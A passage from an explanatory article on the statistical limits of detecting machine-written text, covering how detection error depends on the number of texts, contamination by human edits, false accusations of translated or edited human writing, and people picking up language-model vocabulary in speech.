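| 0.1 | 0.595 | 16 | 461 |
| 0.01 | 0.51 | 161 | about 46,000 |

Chakraborty and colleagues convert these numbers to AUROC as if every pair of distributions reached the maximum AUROC for its TV, which is 0.98 when the TV is 0.8. They argue that the likelihood ratio test always attains this maximum. The test does achieve the largest possible difference between power and false positive rate, but only at one threshold, while AUROC depends on all of them. A TV of 0.8 guarantees an AUROC of only 0.9. Guaranteeing 0.98 requires a TV of 0.96, which by the same formula takes about 780 texts.

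The experiments support the general idea but probably exaggerate the size of the effect. They estimated TV from sequences of one to six words in 500 human and 500 GPT-2 passages, and the corresponding AUROC rose from 58% to 97% as the sequences got longer. However, most six-word sequences occur only once in such a small sample, so two sets of *human* passages would also appear to have a TV close to 1.

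In another experiment, a simple classifier's AUROC rose from 73% for one passage to 97% for two. If the scores are roughly normal, a second independent passage should raise it only to about 81%. The larger jump may have occurred because the same passages appeared in both training and test pairs.

### What accumulation assumes

Sadasivan and colleagues object that the sentences in a document are correlated, and that a teacher can't ask a student for many essays on one assignment. Chakraborty and colleagues have a second theorem for dependent texts, which divides them into independent groups. In each group, a number $\rho$ measures how strongly the expected value for the next text follows the average of the earlier ones. For groups of $c$ texts, the proof requires

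$$\rho\,\frac{c-1}{c} < \frac{\mathrm{TV}}{2}$$

If each group has ten texts and $\rho$ is 0.1, the left side is 0.09. With a TV of 0.1, the theorem gives no guarantee, however many groups the tester collects. The tester could instead use one text from each of 460 groups, but this discards nine-tenths of the data.

As with betting tests, a more basic problem is that an account's texts show how one person writes, not how people write in general. Suppose 45% of human texts and 55% of machine texts are in $A$, so the tester flags accounts with more than 50% of their texts in $A$. If individual people's long-run shares are normally distributed around 45% with a standard deviation of 5 points, 16% of people have a share above 50%. The bound gives a false positive rate of at most 10% after 460 texts and almost zero after a few thousand, but the actual rate would be about 18% after 460 texts and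 would never fall below 16%.

The gap also has to stay the same while the texts accumulate. If TV drops from 0.1 to 0.05, the formula's guarantee requires about 1,840 texts instead of 460. An account's owner can cause such a drop by switching to another model. For the rewritten abstracts, Pangram's miss rate depended strongly on the version of the language model. Ponde, Das and colleagues (2026) conclude in *On the Indistinguishability of Human v/s AI Generated Text* that rewriting can also shrink the gap under certain conditions.

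Finally, the tester must know both distributions, or at least $A$, $p$ and the gap. If the tester assumes $p$ is 45% when it is really 50%, the test will flag about half of all human accounts, however many texts it uses.

### Machine text with human edits

Many texts are partly human and partly machine-written. Li, Chakraborty and Tewari (2026), in *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination*, asked how much of a machine text can come from elsewhere before detection becomes impossible. (This is a different Chakraborty.)

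They assume that each token depends only on a fixed number of previous tokens. Under the null hypothesis, the text comes from one of many possible human writers. Under the alternative, each token comes from the distribution

$$(1-\epsilon)\,P_1 + \epsilon B$$

where $P_1$ is a known language model and $\epsilon$ is the contamination rate. $B$ can be any distribution and can depend on everything written so far. It might represent a person's edits, but it does not have to resemble human writing.

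Li and colleagues judge a test by its highest false positive rate for any writer and its miss rate under the worst contamination. They require the false positive rate to approach zero as the text gets longer. The robust error exponent $E$ is the fastest rate at which the miss rate can then decline, roughly as $\exp(-nE)$ for $n$ tokens. With one known writer and no contamination, this exponent is a KL divergence, by Stein's lemma.

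Their main theorem shows exactly when $E$ is positive. Let $p_1(x\mid s)$ be the probability that the model writes token $x$ after the text $s$, and $p_0(x\mid s)$ the probability that a human writer does. Define

$$D_0 = \min_{\text{writers}}\ \max_{s,\,x}\ \ln\frac{p_1(x\mid s)}{p_0(x\mid s)}$$

If $\epsilon$ is at least $1-e^{-D_0}$, the worst-case false positive and miss rates add up to at least 1 for every test and every text length, which is no better than guessing. If $\epsilon$ is smaller, $E$ is positive, and a suitable test brings both rates toward zero as the text gets longer.

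In the earlier example with "The room was", the model's probabilities for "clean", "cozy" and "loud" are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and people's are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The largest ratio is 0.7/0.4 = 1.75, so detection becomes impossible at a contamination rate of 1 − 1/1.75, or 43%. At that rate, $B$ can be chosen so that the contaminated text matches the human probabilities exactly. If the human writer could also be someone with probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the limit drops to 14%, because the contaminated text only has to match one of the two possible writers.

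In real text, the limit could be much higher. $D_0$ depends on the largest ratio anywhere, so if the model is 100 times as likely as every human writer to use some word in some context, the limit is at least 99%. But that context might occur only once in a million tokens. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not show how long a text has to be. Their optimal test also requires knowing the contamination rate and the possible human writers.

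The optimal test suggests a practical improvement, which is to clip the token scores, much as Radvand and colleagues cap surprisal. The tester raises every score below some minimum to that minimum, which also discards some real evidence of human authorship. By their analysis, clipping improves the guaranteed separation if the contamination rate is higher than the share of human tokens it affects.

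Li and colleagues tested this with three collections of text and three open models. They replaced parts of each machine text, about 220 tokens long, with human passages. The table shows the share of texts that each detector caught at a target false positive rate of 5%.

| Detector | Unchanged text | Unchanged, clipped | 20% human passages | 20% human passages, clipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 92.0% | 92.5% | 58.8% | 85.7% |
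| Surprisal minus entropy | 91.6% | 87.5% | 61.5% | 84.6% |
| Log-probability | 62.6% | 59.7% | 9.2% | 16.8% |

The gains were usually smaller on RAID. Clipping did not improve Binoculars for paraphrased texts. The researchers also chose the minimum score separately for each type or amount of change, which a tester with an unknown text could not do.

### From "different" to "machine-written"

Even with unlimited text and perfect knowledge of both distributions, a test can be wrong about who wrote something. A likelihood ratio test assumes that the source is either $P$ or $Q$. If the source is neither, the test selects the one that fits better, and the likelihood ratio favors that one more strongly as texts are added.

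If an account belongs to a human translator whose distribution of listed words is (0.42, 0.3, 0.28), each sentence adds on average 0.42 ln(0.4/0.5) + 0.28 ln(0.3/0.2) ≈ 0.02 to the log-likelihood ratio of the earlier distributions, $Q$ for machines to $P$ for people. After 1,000 sentences, the typical ratio is about 400 million to one in favour of a machine.

Language, genre and translation can all produce such differences. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) found that detectors trained on English flag human-written Kazakh as machine-generated. Detectors trained on Kazakh did better but still flagged short human texts, and they flagged passages without digits more often than others. The texts treated as human all predate ChatGPT, but some read like machine translations. The researchers caution that people may not have written those, so even an old text may not be human.

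Editing is another explanation. *Style as a Confound* found that professional editing changed the detector scores of academic manuscripts. But Park and colleagues did not also have editors work on machine-written manuscripts, as they acknowledge, so it is unclear whether editing makes human and machine texts harder to tell apart or just moves both in the same direction.

"Machine-written" is also hard to define. Geng and Poibeau (2025), in *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text*, note that some definitions include any text that a machine has modified, while others cover only text that it generated. They argue that detectors usually target only models' responses to common, direct prompts. Whether a text is human or machine-written depends on how it was produced, but a detector can analyze only the text itself.

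These definitions affect the measured error rates. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* notes that Pangram calls a text AI-assisted only if the amount of AI editing passes a threshold, while the study's benchmarks define the term differently. The researchers therefore did not score Pangram on texts in which a model had put a person's ideas into words.

Researchers often cannot check whether a recent text was machine-generated. Isley and colleagues could not measure how many AI-written admissions essays the detectors missed, because they had no record of which applicants had used AI.

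### People who adopt machine style

People may also start to write like language models even when they don't use one. Written text is poor evidence of this, since a model may have supplied the words. In *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025) call this problem "human-authorship indeterminacy" and study unscripted speech instead.

One study compared word use in 17 science and technology podcasts before and after 2022, using 22.1 million words split about evenly between the two periods. Twenty words that language models overuse became about 23% more common on average, while synonyms of such words barely changed. Of the 20 words, 14 became more common and six became less common. The frequency of "surpass" more than doubled, but "crucial" and "realm" became significantly less common.

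The researchers do not determine what caused the change. Part of it may come from a different mix of speakers, since Lex Fridman's podcast grew from 21% to 31% of all the words.

Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, have stronger evidence that ChatGPT caused such changes. They analysed 737,083 hours of podcasts, using a classifier to select unscripted conversations. To estimate how each word's use would have changed without ChatGPT, they combined data on other words that had followed the same trend before its release.

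Early versions of ChatGPT favoured the word "delve", which was about 44% more common than expected in science and technology podcasts 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common, 13 of them clearly so. The same analysis showed no such rise when it was repeated with false release dates well before the real one.

They also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The chatbot used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After a three-minute break, the participants described new pictures without the chatbot. They used its word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. This shows that people pick up words from a chatbot, but not how long the effect lasts. People also pick up words from each other.

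The effect can occur in writing too. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), 47 people wrote texts themselves, with and without an AI suggestion in view. With the suggestion, their vocabulary and sentence structure were slightly closer to the AI's output.

So far, the changes in speech are too small to explain the strongest signs of machine writing. "Delve" rose by only 44% in the podcasts, while "meticulous" became almost 35 times as common in one conference's peer reviews. If an estimate of the machine-written share relies on such distinctive words, a 44% rise would hardly change it. Estimates that rely on common words are easier to distort, as the one-list example showed.

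People can also start to use a word less even after models have made it more common. "Delve" became less common in the podcasts from mid-2024, and by the end of the study it was 15% below the expected level in those on science and technology. Yakura and colleagues note that the decline began around the time OpenAI released a newer model, GPT-4o, for free, and as more people recognised the word as a sign of AI writing. A reference sample from before ChatGPT would therefore have understated how often people said "delve" in early 2024 and overstated it later.
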